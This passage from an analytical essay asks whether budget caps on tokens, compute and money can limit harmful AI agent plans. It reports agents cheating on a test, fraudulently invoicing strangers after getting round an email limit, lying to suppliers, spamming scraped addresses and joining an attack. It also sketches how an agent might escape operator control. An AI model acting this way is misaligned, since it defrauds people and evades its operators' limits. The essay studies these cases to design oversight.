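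A fixed cap on tokens or time therefore also becomes less restrictive as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On ExploitGym, the test of exploiting software flaws that OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on in July, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. OpenAI adds that Astra used substantially fewer output tokens, so a token cap becomes less restrictive for harmful skills as well as useful ones.

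An operator could instead cap the number of computing operations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) provides a way to estimate how fast such a cap would loosen. It divides the fall in the price of using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by the fall in hardware prices. This gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, the reduction in operations needed for the same result. For example, if the price of some capability falls sixfold while hardware prices halve, the operations needed have fallen threefold. A dollar cap then loosens by a factor of six and a cap on operations by a factor of three.

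The newest models are still expensive to use. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), a fifth less than its predecessor (eWeek, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). But in a standard set of tests, it generated almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor and averaged 26.54 dollars per task (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026). Falling prices loosen a cap mainly for tasks that models could already do, so a tight cap can still keep an agent from the newest capabilities.

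### A fixed cap on training

Training computation is also a cumulative resource, and an agent with a large enough budget might use it to train a successor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Suppose a regulator caps each training run at 10²⁶ operations. After two years at that rate, a run at the cap would produce a model that once would have taken 36 times as many operations, or 3.6 × 10²⁷. To keep the original limit on capability, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10²⁴.

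Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and a cap at that level wouldn't have prevented them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high. A regulator who relied on outside estimates might have thought the cap was stopping models that it allowed.

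A fixed cap may still slow progress. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If developers need large experiments to find more efficient methods, a cap on those experiments would slow yearly efficiency gains. A limit on each training run wouldn't have this effect if developers could run as many smaller experiments as they liked.

### Cheap actions with large effects

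An agent's average return can be low even when r is high, because r has to cover the best return on any single action. In August 2026, Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests agents, gave seven agents 300 dollars each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing from customers. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the agents spent about 360 dollars on transactions and 2,800 dollars on model fees, which in total is about 450 dollars per agent.

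One of them, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to audit public software projects. When its email provider limited how much it could send, it switched to the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to customers directly. The agent sent 50 invoices to strangers who hadn't ordered anything, totalling 12,350 dollars, or 41 times its starting balance. Sending an invoice takes only a few steps. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices, so it gained nothing. If one in ten recipients had paid an average invoice, it would have gained 1,235 dollars.

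The budget didn't constrain this plan, since a tenth of the money would have been enough. The limit on emails did, but only until the agent found a service whose emails didn't count toward it. Allowing the agent to invoice only customers who had placed an order would have stopped the plan at any budget.

### Choosing the size of a cap

A small enough budget would have stopped the invoices, but it would also have stopped any honest business. To set a reasonable budget, an operator can start with what similar tasks have cost. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) lists 30 programming tasks that took GPT-6 Astra 7.9 hours and cost 375.70 dollars, or about 12.50 dollars per task. But Astra solved only 28% of them, so each solved task cost about 45 dollars. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's price as a software engineer at under 6 dollars an hour. At that rate, 100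 dollars buys more than two working days.

An average isn't a good cap, because some tasks cost far more than others. Suppose 90 of 100 tasks cost 10 dollars each, the other ten cost 60 dollars each, and the operator can't tell beforehand which is which. The average is 15 dollars.

| Cap per task | Tasks finished | Total spent | Left to misuse on a cheap task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90 | $1,000 | $0 |
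| $15 | 90 | $1,050 | $5 |
| $60 | 100 | $1,500 | $50 |
| $15, or $60 with approval | 100 | $1,500 | $5 |

The agent finishes the same tasks with a cap of 15 dollars as with a cap of 10, but wastes more money on the tasks it fails. With a cap of 60 dollars it finishes every task, but on most of them the unspent money is five times what it legitimately spent. The last rule avoids this surplus by making the agent ask for more money, which it has to do on 10 of 100 tasks. This works only if the approver can tell whether a task is difficult or the agent is exaggerating.

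A cap that is too small can waste everything spent, as in some of the *Agent in a Bottle* runs. The right size also depends on the model. If fees build up evenly over the simulated year in Vending-Bench, a $100 cap on model fees would stop GPT-6 Astra after about 45 days, while GPT-6 Sol would reach day 351. An operator can use the shadow price, the value of one more unit of budget, to judge whether an increase is worthwhile, but the result would be very different for the two models.

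A tight budget may also lead the operator to choose a less trustworthy model. Andon Labs found that Astra never lied in Vending-Bench, whereas Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Sol finished with 93% of Astra's balance for an eighth of the fees, so an operator who looked only at cost and profit would choose it.

### Do harmful plans need a larger budget?

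Let U be the cost of the useful work and H the cost of the cheapest harmful plan that the operator wants to prevent. A cap B allows the work and prevents the plan only if

U ≤ B < H.

If H is smaller than U, no cap can do both. Even if H is much larger, the gap may not last. Suppose U is 20 dollars, H is 500 and the operator sets the cap at 100. If the cost of a given capability falls fivefold in a year, H drops to 100 dollars and the cap no longer rules out the plan. The useful task then costs 4 dollars, so the operator could safely lower the cap to 20. But people tend to give cheaper and more capable agents bigger jobs, and an operator who has done so may no longer be able to lower the cap.

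The evidence suggests that H is very low for small-scale misconduct. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. One false sentence in an email the agent had to write anyway cut the price by 26%, which would save $350 on 1,000 sodas. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) refers to deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in several earlier Claude models and describes Fable 5 as a step back towards it.

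Honest methods can cost more than dishonest ones. All 12 sales in Make Me a Million-Bench came through paid advertisements. In Bottleneck Labs' test, which had no rule against unsolicited messages, the agents sent 2,797 emails. One agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from a public forum. A smaller budget would have made advertising harder to afford but done little to prevent the spam.

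Budgets are easier to defend as a limit on large, sustained plans. An agent that wanted to survive outside its operator's control would have to obtain computers, install itself on them, keep its access and avoid detection, and most of these steps use computation. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is consistent with this, since it took hundreds of agents and much preparation, and agents with larger allowances were more likely to join the message board behind it. The SysAdmin tests, in which power-seeking was more common on longer tasks, are weaker evidence for this.

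But ordinary work is becoming just as long. Latent.Space reports that Astra can work coherently on a single task for billions of tokens, and an operator who budgets that many for engineering also gives the agent enough for a harmful plan of similar length.

These cases don't measure H. The July attack shows what one group of agents spent their allowances on, but not the minimum such an attack would need, and a better-planned attack might need far less. Evaluators could estimate H better by running the same test of harmful tasks, such as ExploitGym, at several budgets and recording the smallest one at which the model succeeds. They could then compare that figure with the budget the same model needs for ordinary jobs, and would have to repeat this whenever a more efficient model came out.
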